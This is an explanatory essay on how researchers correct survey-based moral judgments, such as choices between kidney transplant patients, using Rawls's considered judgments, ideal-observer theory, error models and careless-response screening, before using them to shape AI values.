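# Correcting human moral judgments before using them as evidence for AI values

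## What it means to correct a moral judgment

Some proposals for giving AI systems moral values start with surveys. Researchers describe a choice to a large number of people, ask which option is right, and fit a statistical model to the answers so that a system can choose roughly as those people would. But survey answers are imperfect evidence of what people think. People click through questions without reading them, misunderstand the situation, or are swayed by things they wouldn't defend as reasons. Many researchers therefore want to correct the answers before fitting the model.

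A raw judgment is the verdict a respondent first gave. A correction, which philosophers also call an idealization, is any step that drops, reweights or replaces raw judgments, or asks for them again, to get closer to what people would judge under better conditions. Much of the dispute about corrections is over who decides which conditions count as better.

### One answer about one kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked 82 online participants to choose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In one pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependants, had waited five years, would be able to work 10 hours afterwards (presumably per week), and had a normal weight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one elderly dependant, had waited seven years, would be able to work 30 hours, and was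 overweight. About 63% of the answers favoured A.

When a respondent chooses A, a designer wants to conclude that, for this person, five more years of life and a second dependant outweigh two more years of waiting. That conclusion could be wrong in at least four ways.

The respondent may not have read the question, and may be picking whoever appears on the left. To catch this, Boerstler and colleagues included pairs in which the transplant would take years off one patient's life, and discarded any session in which a participant got such a pair wrong. The respondent may also have lacked a fact, and supposed that B, having managed seven years, could manage a few more. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) describes a similar Duke University survey in which the patient who misses out will probably stay on dialysis and die within a year. B's weight may have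 put the respondent off, although the same person would say, if asked, that nobody should be denied a kidney because of their looks. Or the answer may not fit the respondent's other answers. Given another pair with the same trade-off between years of life and years of waiting, they favour the patient who has waited longer, and can't name a difference that would explain why.

A might still be the right choice in all four situations, but the designer can no longer use the answer to learn what they wanted to know.

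### Rawls's competent judges and considered judgments

The idea of sorting good moral verdicts from bad ones before building on them is much older than the surveys. The philosopher John Rawls developed it in his 1951 paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. He wanted a reasonable method for settling conflicts of interest and modeled it on inductive logic, where one collects the inferences that sensible people find convincing, then looks for the rules that would produce them. Doing the same in ethics requires deciding whose verdicts to collect, and which of their verdicts.

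Rawls proposed relying on the moral judgments of competent judges. These are people who are at least normally intelligent, know ordinary facts about the world and the particular facts of the case, and have a sympathetic grasp of the interests at stake, from experience or imagination. They are also reasonable, which means that they look for arguments on both sides, stay willing to reconsider, and try to allow for their own prejudices. Rawls deliberately left the judges' conclusions out of these criteria. He meant to support moral principles by pointing out that competent judges follow them, and the argument would be circular if he had picked the judges for following them. A rule that drops survey respondents because they disagree too often with the majority has this problem.

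Even a competent judge has bad days, so Rawls set seven further conditions on the verdicts themselves. Those that pass are considered judgments. Researchers running a kidney survey could check some of these conditions and not others:

| Rawls's condition | Can researchers check it in a kidney survey? |
|---|---|
| The judge runs no risk by giving the verdict | Yes; anonymity mostly secures it |
| The judge stands to gain nothing personally | Mostly; they can ask whether the respondent knows someone who needs a kidney |
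| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably a familiar and not especially difficult one | Yes, and the survey fails, because the patients are fictional |
| The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and all sides have had a hearing | Partly; they can supply facts and test understanding, but no patient pleads a case |
| The judge feels certain | Yes, by asking |
| Competent judges give the same verdict on similar cases, at other times and places | Yes, by repeating questions and comparing people |
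| The judge is not consciously applying an ethical principle | Barely; they have only the respondent's own account |

Applied strictly, Rawls's conditions would exclude almost everything in most datasets. The ban on hypothetical cases alone would rule out nearly every survey. The requirement of agreement would exclude almost as much. Rawls saw no ground for confidence in a judgment that competent people dispute, so a pair of patients that split respondents 63 to 37 would be excluded unless the dissenters turned out to be incompetent. The remaining pairs would be ones that hardly need a survey, such as a pair in the same study where one patient stood to gain 20 years and the other five, and over 99% of answers agreed. Rawls also required careful inquiry, but the median answer to the disputed pair took seven seconds, although participants could see the pair up to twenty times, so familiarity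 may explain some of that speed.

Rawls later loosened his requirements. The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published 1971) describes considered judgments as those in which our moral capacities are "most likely to be displayed without distortion". He suggests leaving out verdicts that people give hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. The passage does not exclude hypothetical cases or require judges to agree. This version is much closer to what survey researchers can use.

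The same passage compares moral theory to grammar, citing the linguist Noam Chomsky. Native speakers can tell well-formed sentences from bad ones, and a grammar tries to state the principles behind that ability. Linguists call this ability competence and distinguish it from performance, which is what speakers actually say, including their mistakes. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, by the philosophers Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), proposes training an AI system on corrected judgments about kidney allocation and explicitly compares raw judgments to performance and corrected ones to competence.

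The parallel with linguistics makes a good case that discarding some answers is legitimate. But the parallel is limited, because a whole population can hold an appalling moral view even when its members are calm and informed. In linguistics, by contrast, once a linguist has described how English speakers settle on using English, there is no further question of whether they are all wrong about it.

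Rawls also allowed for revising settled views. He expected that people would often give up judgments that conflict with a principle they find attractive, especially if they found an explanation that undermined the original judgment. In 1951 he gave the example of people who blame someone for a trait that person could not have changed by choice. When reminded of the rule against such blame, they often withdraw it. Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches after weighing various principles and either revising their judgments to fit or keeping their original judgments.

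How far this moves someone depends on what they consider. If they only look at principles close to what they already think, they will remove some inconsistencies in their views. If they look at every plausible alternative and the arguments for it, their views may change a lot. Rawls thought moral philosophy was concerned with the second, more demanding process, but he doubted that anyone could complete it and left open whether the result depends on where one starts. He also said that, for his purposes, only the views of the author and the reader counted. Doing something similar with thousands of strangers extends the method considerably.

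### The ideal observer

Another tradition starts from an imaginary judge instead of filtering real people's judgments. Its best-known version is the ideal observer, which the philosopher Roderick Firth described in the early 1950s. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) lists the observer's six features: it knows every non-ethical fact, can hold all of them in mind at once, has no stake in the matter, is dispassionate, is consistent, and is otherwise normal.

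*On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) defends theories in which an ideal observer's approval makes an act right. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg need only the weaker claim that the observer's verdict is evidence of what is right. They also require less of the observer than Firth did. Their observer must be informed, rational and impartial, because they take ignorance, confusion and bias to be the common sources of moral error.

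*On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* argues that we can predict how an omniscient observer would react without being omniscient, much as we can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation. This seems right in principle, but we can check our predictions about bats by watching them, and we can't watch the observer. The closest equivalent in survey research is to give some respondents the missing facts, ask them again, and compare their new answers with the prediction. Where that is impossible, the prediction rests on the researcher's assumptions.

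### A simple model of error

It helps to write a survey answer as a sum:

**observed answer = settled view + systematic distortion + random error**

In a choice between two patients, A and B, each term can be treated as a push towards one or the other, and the respondent picks the patient with the stronger total push. The settled view is what the respondent would still hold after the passing influences are gone.

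Random error, such as the effect of a mood or a misplaced click, changes from one occasion to the next and pushes equally often in either direction. Asking again is a good way to reduce it. If someone answers wrongly on 14% of occasions, independently each time, the majority of three answers is wrong only about 5% of the time.

A systematic distortion shifts answers in the same direction every time, so averaging more answers doesn't remove it. Suppose a respondent's settled view favors A by one unit, and a loaded wording shifts answers 1.5 units towards B. The average of a thousand answers would then favor B by half a unit, with very little uncertainty around the wrong conclusion. To find a distortion, researchers have to vary the suspected cause, for example by changing the wording or supplying a missing fact, and see whether the answers change.

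The model assumes that there is a settled view to find, but there may not be one. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who puts equity ahead of efficiency one day and says the reverse the next, and note that we wouldn't know which policy the doctor really prefers, "if either". *Indecision Modeling* (2020) studies indecision about kidney patients directly, whereas earlier work had looked only at strict preferences. People also change their minds for good reasons between sessions, and the model has no term for such changes.

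It is harder still to decide what belongs to a person's moral view and what distorts it. Someone may hesitate to give a kidney to a heavy drinker out of prejudice against drinkers, or out of a belief that people bear responsibility for their own illnesses. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg leave the decision to the respondents. They argue that ignorance, inattention and bias are distortions "even according to people who are subject to them", since people cite these things when they criticise each other's judgments. This amounts to an endorsement test, under which a correction is acceptable only if the people whose judgments it changes would accept it by their own standards. The test works well for someone who misread the question, but less well for the drinker case, because people can agree that bias is bad and still disagree about whether they are biased.

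### Four things to do with a suspect answer

Researchers can drop an answer from the data. Boerstler and colleagues dropped failed sessions, participants who gave fewer than 300 responses, and unusually slow answers. Dropping answers takes little effort and is easy to report. It also changes who is in the sample, which is harmless only if the people removed would have judged much like those who remain.

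Researchers can keep an answer but change its weight, so that someone who chose A nine times out of ten counts for more than someone who chose A six times out of ten. This loses less information than discarding the answer. But a person can waver because a case is hard, and the weights then favour people who find it easy.

Researchers can adjust people's answers with a model by estimating how much the wording or a missing fact influenced them, then subtracting that effect. For example, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest that an AI system could predict what people would say if they had seen a scenario worded in two different ways. No respondent gave the resulting verdict, so its accuracy depends on the model.

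Researchers can also ask respondents again under better conditions, with the facts supplied, more time, or both wordings of the question side by side. The new verdict is the respondent's own, which is an advantage over an estimate. But asking again is expensive, and whoever chooses which facts and arguments to present has some influence over the answer.

### Evidence of what?

Which kind of correction makes sense depends on what the corrected data are for. Designers might want evidence of what is morally right, of what a particular person really values, or of what policy a public could accept as legitimate. People often confuse these purposes, so it helps to follow one answer through all three.

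An earlier study by Boerstler and colleagues included past crimes as a patient feature. Suppose a respondent refuses to give a kidney to anyone who has committed a serious crime. The respondent has read the question, knows the facts, and gives the same answer every time.

If the aim is to find out what is right, a settled judgment isn't enough. Someone also has to ask whether an old crime has any bearing on who should live. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, argue that an intuition can help to justify a moral view, but not if it comes from prejudice. They say a preference for saving one's own ethnic group should count for nothing, however strong it is. A researcher who thinks hostility to ex-offenders is similar will remove the crime's influence from the data, even if the respondent objects.

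If the aim is to learn what a person values, the researcher should remove from their judgment only what they would disown. Correcting it to fit someone else's principles would ruin the data. Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial adviser also works from the user's own principles, giving advice of the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Suppose a respondent objects to giving ex-offenders transplants and wrongly believes that ex-offenders do badly after them. The researcher should remove the objection only if the respondent would drop it on learning that this belief is false.

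Savulescu and colleagues hold that legitimacy in a liberal democracy depends on the public having a role in shaping policy, and that public support counts at least somewhat in a policy's favour. When legitimacy is the goal, who gets to answer matters more than how any one respondent reasons. If people with criminal convictions rarely take online surveys, the researcher should reweight the sample so that they count in proportion to their numbers. Dropping ill-informed respondents also becomes harder to defend, because their answers work a little like votes, and citizens don't lose the vote for being ill-informed.

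Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope that corrected judgments will both be closer to people's real values and serve as evidence of what is right. But someone may accept every correction that their own standards recommend and still hold a bad view, so their corrected judgment may reflect their values without being good evidence of what is right.

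## The kidney-allocation proposal, step by step

The most explicit plan for correcting the public's moral judgments and building them into an AI system comes from Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021). They begin with a transplant surgeon who told them about a call at 3 a.m. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some of the patients more than others. A hospital ethics committee would have more time, but its members rarely read everything carefully, and their values may differ from those of the public that pays for the hospital. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose software that could tell the surgeon what he himself would say if he were informed, rational and impartial.

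One way to build such software is to program a moral theory into it, but someone has to choose the theory, and people disagree about which is right. Another is to give a machine-learning system thousands of written moral problems and let it find patterns. That takes a huge amount of data, because any word might matter, and the system can't give reasons that people would recognise. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a hybrid, in which people name the features that matter and machine learning works out how those features combine.

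### Choosing the features

The first step is a survey that asks which features of patients should influence who gets a kidney and which should not. The plan was to ask the general public as well as doctors and hospital administrators. Researchers use the features that respondents say should matter as the learning system's categories, and leave out those that respondents say should not, so that the system doesn't pick up influences that people themselves regard as biases.

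Respondents are often vague and use different words for the same thing, so researchers then clarify the features and merge duplicates. They can also add features from philosophers' lists, in case respondents who spent only a few minutes on the survey missed something they would recognise as relevant. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that this editing requires assumptions and can introduce bias. To guard against that, they would show the edited list to new participants, ask whether anything should be added or removed, and repeat this if necessary.

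If researchers add a feature that nobody cares about, the new participants can strike it out. But they may not notice if researchers merge two features that some people would keep apart. For example, someone who thinks past drinking should count only if it caused the kidney disease can't express that by agreeing or disagreeing with "alcohol abuse".

The group's preliminary surveys sorted the features as follows:

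| Participants' view | Features |
|---|---|
| Should count (almost all agreed) | Urgency of need, time on the waiting list, likelihood of success, age, current health, life expectancy, quality of life after the transplant |
| Should count (most agreed) | Smoking and drug or alcohol abuse, before or after diagnosis |
| Should not count (the vast majority agreed) | Race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth, reliance on government assistance |
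| Controversial | Mental health, violent or non-violent crime, number of children or elderly dependants |

The paper sets no percentage at which a feature becomes controversial, so researchers also have to choose that threshold. The group's later studies included dependants and past crimes in the cases anyway, and used each respondent's choices to infer whether those features mattered to that person.

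### Building conflicts and fitting a model

People seem better at saying which features matter than how much they matter, so the next step is to construct cases in which the features conflict and infer the weights from people's choices. Three features produce only three basic conflicts, each setting one feature against the other two, but the number grows exponentially as features are added. Even if we ignore the size of the differences and consider only which patient each feature favours, nine features produce 255 conflicts and twenty produce more than half a million. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest studying a few features at a time and asking only about the conflicts that reveal most about how people weigh them.

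The group later tested this shortcut on simulated respondents. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared random questions with questions that an algorithm chose based on earlier answers. The algorithm's questions worked better when the answers were only slightly noisy and the algorithm assumed roughly the right kind of decision rule. When a simulated respondent's values changed drastically partway through and there were many features, the algorithm's questions worked no better than random ones, and sometimes worse, because the algorithm still relied on answers that reflected the old values.

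On the group's survey website, participants could also flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, which provides information that a forced choice would not. For example, someone who flips a coin between patients who would gain 20 and 21 years of life may still think life expectancy is relevant, but apparently considers one year too small a difference to decide between them.

Researchers then fit a separate model to each person's choices. In the simplest kind, each patient's score is a weighted sum of their features, and the gap between the two scores determines how likely the person is to choose A:

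**probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))**

Suppose a respondent comparing the two patients from the opening example gives 0.1 points for each year of life gained, 0.4 for each dependant and 0.2 for each year of waiting, and ignores work hours and body weight. These weights are invented. A, with 25 years to gain, two dependants and five years of waiting, scores 4.3. B, with 20 years to gain, one dependant and seven years of waiting, scores 3.8. The gap of 0.5 gives a 62% chance that the respondent chooses A.

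Because people named the features themselves, researchers can hope to read the weights as each person's reasons. But Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg doubted that moral considerations simply add together. Many people think having five or ten children is a reason to give a patient the kidney, but they might think otherwise if the patient had been convicted of child abuse.

### How people decide between patients

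For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public to find out how people make these choices. Participants imagined helping a hospital committee design its allocation rules. They discussed which features should count, then chose between the patients in three pairs and explained each choice. In the first pair, two features the participant considered relevant favored different patients. The other two pairs were the same for everyone, and the researchers picked them because participants in an earlier study had often changed their answers when shown them again.

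Half the participants used thresholds or otherwise departed from simple weights. Three of them considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, so a second child made no difference. If the respondent in the example above thought this way, the gap between A and B would shrink from 0.5 to 0.1, and the chance of choosing A would fall to about 52%. Other participants let one feature change the importance of another, for example by counting child dependants only if they were young. In difficult cases, eight participants relied on a single feature, while four added up points for each patient.

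Many participants said that weighing features best described what they did, but they could say only which features weighed more, not how much each weighed. This supports the 2021 decision to infer weights from choices. However, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while discussing it, which is awkward for the method because it sorts the features before showing anyone a case. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then started using them as a sign of quality of life. By then, the method could already have discarded working hours.

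Twenty people judging three pairs each are too few to show how common these habits are, and people's accounts of their reasoning may not match what drives their choices. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) analyzed choices made by 55 participants in the group's earlier surveys. Their model transforms each feature, which allows for thresholds and for one feature changing how another counts, then adds up the results. They fitted it to 70% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest.

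The new model predicted 90% of the remaining choices in both surveys, while the ordinary weighted sum predicted 90% in one and 89% in the other. According to the new model, one participant valued extra years of life only when a patient had no dependants. The weighted sum did not show this, but it still predicted 76% of that person's choices, against 78% for the new model. The gap was also two percentage points for a simulated respondent whom the researchers had programmed to use thresholds.

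So simple models predict most of the choices people make in these surveys without representing how people make them. This is enough to predict more answers of the same kind. But correcting a judgment means predicting what someone would say in conditions they haven't faced, and two models that fit the existing answers equally well can make different predictions for those conditions.

A different team studying heart transplants also found that weighted sums are hard to beat. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations, and none of the resulting methods predicted choices more accurately than the weighted sum. These participants were comparing the overall results of an allocation system, such as deaths on the waiting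 list and survival after transplants. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that asking people to choose between individual patients confuses means with ends. This is a good objection if the aim is to set hospital policy, because someone might favour the parent in every pair yet be unhappy with a system that leaves childless patients waiting for years. The objection is weaker against software that advises a surgeon, who does have to choose between patients.

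### Correcting the model

So far, the model predicts what people say, including their mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would reduce bias by withholding features such as race and then checking for indirect effects. They would measure the effects of ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information, an idea they take from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall's claim that better-informed Americans would reject the death penalty.

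To test for confusion, researchers would vary how much participants have to keep in mind. Some pairs of patients would differ in three features, others in six or nine. Suppose a participant gives waiting time little weight when there are three features but a lot when there are nine. The extra features have evidently changed the judgment, perhaps by overwhelming the participant. If so, researchers would predict what the participant would say if they weren't overwhelmed.

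Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that it might not be easy to tell confusion from legitimate dependence on context. For example, if the extra features include a child-abuse conviction, a respondent has a good reason to stop counting the patient's children in the patient's favour. The interviews suggest that such cases could be common. One participant decided that the pros and cons of two patients cancelled out, so they chose whoever had waited longest. On the three-six-nine test, this approach could look like confusion, because waiting time would matter more when there were more considerations to cancel out. But the participant could explain the choice, and using waiting time to break ties is a reasonable policy.

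Researchers could narrow the problem by adding only features that the respondent has already called irrelevant. If the weights still shifted, it would be harder to attribute the shift to context. Researchers would still have to decide how large a shift counts as confusion and whether the answer to the simpler question is better, since a person who sees only three features may be clear-headed because they are missing something important.

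In 2021 most of this was still a plan. The group had preliminary results on which features people consider relevant and had begun to collect choices between patients. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg described their tests for ignorance and confusion as rough suggestions, not all of which they had tried, and reported no corrected judgments. The group's later studies of stability, question selection and modelling mostly concern the raw judgments that any correction would have to start from.

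### Whose standards?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want all their corrections to pass the endorsement test, so that nobody is held to standards they reject. Their correction for ignorance comes closest. When new information changes a participant's judgment, the authors count the new judgment as better only if the information is relevant and the participant agrees that it is. A participant who learns something about a patient and thinks it shouldn't matter can therefore reject the correction.

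The correction for bias has no such condition. The authors justify leaving out wealth or religion by noting that most of their respondents agreed these features shouldn't count. But a respondent who disagreed would have their judgment corrected by the majority's standards. The authors add that they could exclude these features "on other grounds as well", presumably moral ones. Excluding religion from kidney allocation may well be right whatever survey respondents say, but doing so for that reason no longer helps people apply their own standards.

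The surgeon at 3 a.m. may not be able to settle the matter by accepting or rejecting the prediction. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that she can be more confident if the prediction matches her judgment, and that she has a reason to stop and think if it doesn't. But an experiment from the same group gives some reason to distrust her acceptance. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues had participants answer 14 questions and then gave them a random assessment of their morality, which some believed came from an AI. Those who believed an AI had told them they would care more about life expectancy went on to favour patients with higher life expectancy. If a made-up description can shift people's judgments like this, a surgeon might come to agree with a prediction because she has just read it.

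### Artificial improved democracy

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope to extend the method to law, business, the military and personal life, under the name "artificial improved democracy". They call it democracy because it surveys the public, and improved because it corrects common errors. Researchers would ask the public or experts to describe moral problems in a given area, then repeat the steps from the kidney project. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would also apply the method to informed consent in medicine. Patients who join early-phase cancer trials often expect far more benefit than they are likely to get, and researchers could study which of them would still take part if they understood the odds.

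The method produces a model of each person, but a hospital needs one policy for everybody. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note several competing ways to combine the models and say it isn't clear which is best. This is a large gap in a proposed form of democracy, because the choice can determine who gets their way when people disagree. Keswani and colleagues add that a combined model can't represent a population if the individual models are inaccurate. They suggest drawing on citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of people discuss an issue and try to reach a consensus.

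The 2021 paper also answers critics who fear that people relying on a moral AI will lose the skill of judging for themselves and will struggle to notice its mistakes. It argues that these dangers are overblown, can be minimised, and matter less than the benefits, and it compares the software to GPS. The comparison doesn't help much with the worry about unnoticed mistakes, because drivers usually discover that the GPS was wrong when they end up in the wrong place, while a surgeon who follows bad moral advice may never find out. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) treats the loss of skill as a real risk and tries to work out the conditions under which moral advice from a machine would improve people.

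Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would leave the final decision to the doctor. Most of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed wanted something similar. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with significant human oversight.

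## Screening out careless and automated answers

Every correction in the kidney project assumes that respondents read the questions, but some don't. Careless responding means answering without regard to the question's content. It differs from lying because, as Denison and Wiernik point out in *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous* (2022), faking an answer requires reading the question. It also differs from failing to understand. Pölzler, in *Insufficient Effort Responding in Experimental Philosophy*, counts only people who could have made the effort and didn't, so someone with a weak grasp of the survey's language isn't careless in this sense, though their answers may be no more informative.

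Estimates of the rate of careless answering depend heavily on how researchers look for it. Shamon and Berning (2020), in *Attention Check Items and Instructions in Online Surveys*, list earlier studies with rates from 3.5% to 78%. The lowest figure counts people who repeatedly picked the same option, while the highest comes from questions that hide the real instruction in a long block of text. Pölzler's best guess is about 10% of respondents.

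Short moral surveys also get careless answers. In a study that took about five minutes, Pölzler and a colleague asked people whether they agreed with various moral sentences or thought them true. About 18% failed a check that only required them to pick the leftmost of five fields, and 48% finished so quickly that they probably didn't have time to read everything carefully.

### Five detectors

| Detector | Whom it catches | Whom it misses |
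|---|---|---|
| Instructed item, such as "Choose strongly disagree for this item" | People who aren't reading at that moment | People who skim the survey looking for checks |
| Response time | People who answer faster than anyone could read | People who are slow because they are watching television |
| Runs of identical answers | People who keep clicking the same option | People who click at random or alternate between options |
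| Contradictory pairs, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk" | People who agree with everything | Random clickers who happen to give opposite answers |
| Repeated items | Most random clickers, given enough repeats | People who always click the same option, if the options stay in the same order |

Very fast answers are a good sign of inattention, but Rettig and Blom (2024) note that researchers have struggled to set a cutoff. A cutoff of two seconds per item might suit one-line personality statements, but it is far too lenient for a description of two patients with five features each, unless the respondent has already seen that pair many times.

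Denison and Wiernik suggest judging runs of identical answers by whether a careful person could produce them. In a kidney survey where the patients' left and right positions are random, a respondent with real preferences has about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the left-hand patient twenty times in a row. The same run would be much weaker evidence of carelessness on a questionnaire whose twenty items all cover similar feelings.

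Repeated items are hard to use for screening because attentive people also answer inconsistently. Suppose a survey shows five pairs of patients twice. Someone clicking at random has a 3% chance of giving the same answer both times on all five, so requiring five matches removes nearly all random clickers. However, an attentive person who answers against their settled view 14% of the time repeats an answer about 76% of the time, and has only a 25% chance of five matches. Requiring at least three matches keeps about 90% of such people, but also half of the random clickers.

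Researchers need detectors for both repetitive and random answering. Denison and Wiernik criticise an experiment that found detectors based on long runs of the same answer useless. The experimenters had told participants either to pick any option, whether or not it applied to them, or to choose the opposite of their true answer, and neither instruction was likely to produce such runs.

### How carelessness inflates rare views

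Suppose a share c of respondents answer a two-option question at random, and the rest answer carefully. If q is the share of careful respondents who support some view, the survey will show support of

**p = (1 − c)q + c/2**

With c = 0.2, a view that 2% of careful people hold appears in the results at 11.6%, and a view that 90% hold appears at 82%. Measured support moves towards 50%, and rare views grow the most in proportion. A designer who learns that 2% of people approve of torturing prisoners for fun will probably ignore them, but one who sees 12% may start to wonder whether an AI system should make room for that view.

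A bigger sample doesn't help, because each new batch of respondents brings the same share of random clickers.

Carelessness also distorts the weights that researchers infer from choices between patients. In the kidney proposal's scoring formula, a gap of 4.6 points between two patients means that 99% of answers favour the better one. If a fifth of the answers are random, that share drops to 89%, and a model fitted to everyone's answers together will estimate the gap at about 2.1. A gap of 0.5 shrinks only to 0.4. The estimates therefore shrink most for people's strongest convictions, making them look more like mild preferences.

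Suppose we add a check that 90% of careful people and 50% of careless people pass, like the rule of three matches out of five. In a sample of 1,000, it keeps 720 of the 800 careful people and 100 of the 200 careless ones. The careless share falls from 20% to about 12%, but the view held by 2% still appears to be held by about 7.9%. Three such checks would bring that last figure down to about 4%, as long as passing one by luck didn't make anyone more likely to pass the next. They would also remove 27% of the careful people.

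Researchers could instead keep everyone and solve the formula for q:

**q = (p − c/2) / (1 − c)**

Putting in 11.6% and c = 0.2 gives back the true 2%. But the result is very sensitive to c, which researchers have to estimate. With the same 11.6%, c = 0.15 gives 4.8% and c = 0.25 gives a negative number.

The formula also assumes that careless people split evenly between the options. If the survey randomises which patient appears on the left, this is roughly true even of people who always click left, so randomising is an easy way to make the correction more trustworthy. Randomising doesn't help when people accept or reject a single statement, because some careless people agree with any statement. If the whole careless fifth agreed, the 2% view would show up at 21.6%, and the formula would only reduce that to 14.5%. Even when the assumption holds, q describes only the careful respondents,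 not what the careless ones would have said if they had read the question.

### False correlations

*Careless Responding* (2024) argues that careless answers frequently create or inflate effects. Psychologists long believed that such answers add noise and so hide real effects.

For example, if 2% of careful respondents hold each of two unrelated views, and 200 of 1,000 respondents click at random, about 116 people will endorse the first view. About 100 of them are random clickers, and half of those will also endorse the second view. So about 43% of the people who endorse the first view will endorse the second, compared with 7% of everyone else. The correlation is about 0.36, even though the views are unrelated among people who read the questions. If only 5% of respondents clicked at random, it would still be about 0.26.

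The 2024 paper reanalysed data from three high-profile articles whose authors had screened rigorously. Without that screening, many of the published effects would have been larger, sometimes dramatically. The paper also reviewed studies with paid online samples in two prominent psychology journals and found that most researchers had done little or no screening.

Careless answers can even reverse the correlation between two questions. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I like order" and "I crave chaos". Answers to the two statements in a pair should correlate negatively. He recruited from Connect and Prolific, two platforms with a reputation for good data, and from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people do small online tasks for pay. One MTurk sample was open to anyone in the US, and the other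 only to workers with over 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%.

| Sample | Share of people removed | Pairs with a significant positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Connect (100 people) | None | 0% |
| Prolific (100) | None | 0% |
| MTurk, open (400) | None | 96% |
| MTurk, open, screened | 47% | 67% |
| MTurk, experienced workers (600) | None | 96% |
| MTurk, experienced workers, screened | 61% | 26% |

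In the open MTurk sample, people who said they talk a lot were more likely to also say they rarely talk, even after screening that many researchers would consider adequate. The screening removed anyone who took under two seconds per item, gave the same answer to more than half the items in a row, or failed at least two of four instructed items.

Random clicking would only have pushed these correlations towards zero. Kay attributes them to people who give the same answer throughout, or who alternate between two neighbouring answers such as "Agree" and "Strongly agree" to avoid detection. The run detector doesn't catch people who alternate, and instructed items catch them only if they fail to notice those items.

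Kay recommends a moratorium on MTurk studies. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, dispute an earlier study that deemed just 2.6% of MTurk participants valid, and place responsibility for data quality on researchers instead of recruitment platforms. But choosing a platform is part of that responsibility, and in Kay's data it helped far more than screening did. Switching from MTurk may not cost more either, since Kay cites a comparison in which each high-quality respondent cost $4.36 on MTurk and $1.90 on Prolific, assuming the same base pay.

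### Careful people who fail

Some people fail attention checks for good reasons. Curran and Hauser (2019), in *I'm paid biweekly, just not by leprechauns*, studied statements that researchers expect every thoughtful person to reject, such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". Judging by the title, a careful person might agree because they are paid every two weeks.

Curran and Hauser had people in two samples talk through a series of attention-check items. Participants occasionally gave valid justifications for the "wrong" answer. How often this happened varied a lot between items, and those written for the purpose worked better than borrowed or improvised ones.

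Contradictory pairs have a similar weakness, because researchers can be wrong about which statements contradict each other. Kay dropped one of his original pairs, "I seldom feel blue" and "I am generally a happy person", after realising that they mean much the same thing. He also concedes that someone could like to play it safe and still find danger exciting.

Moral statements make it easier to mistake careful respondents for careless ones. A researcher might treat "Lying is wrong" and "You should lie to protect a friend" as contradictory, and remove everyone who accepts both. But many of those people will have read both statements closely and think that lying is wrong unless there is a good enough reason for it. Attention checks in a moral survey should therefore have no moral content. Otherwise, researchers may remove people for their moral views, or just for disagreeing with the majority.

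Removing careless people doesn't always improve the results. *Can carelessness be captured?*, a study of three samples, found that more careful participants made fewer errors on a timed test of associations. But carelessness did not consistently predict the attitudes participants formed towards unfamiliar social groups, and the study advises caution about removing people based on such measures. Removing people also shrinks the sample, which is a drawback, especially if some groups fail checks more often than others.

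Shamon and Berning randomly assigned members of a commercial panel and a volunteer panel to surveys with or without checks, and found that the checks tended to motivate people. Researchers' common worry that respondents will resent being tested and put in less effort therefore seems exaggerated.

### A survey about eternal punishment

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey in which screening removed about two thirds of the respondents. The researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in the US, the UK, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia about extreme punishment. One question was whether we should create hell if it didn't exist, so that all evil people would suffer forever.

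The researchers analysed the answers of only 1,084 people. Respondents had to pass two attention checks, say that they had answered with complete honesty, and give a plausible age. They also used one slider to say what share of all people deserve extremely happy lives, and a later one to say what share deserve unbearable pain forever. The researchers excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%. They allowed the extra 10% for bad arithmetic and for people who had changed their minds and couldn't go back.

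Filtering out careless and automated answers changed some results substantially. In an almost unfiltered sample of 2,980 people, a quarter of Chinese respondents said that at least 58% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. After filtering, a quarter of Chinese respondents said at least 10%.

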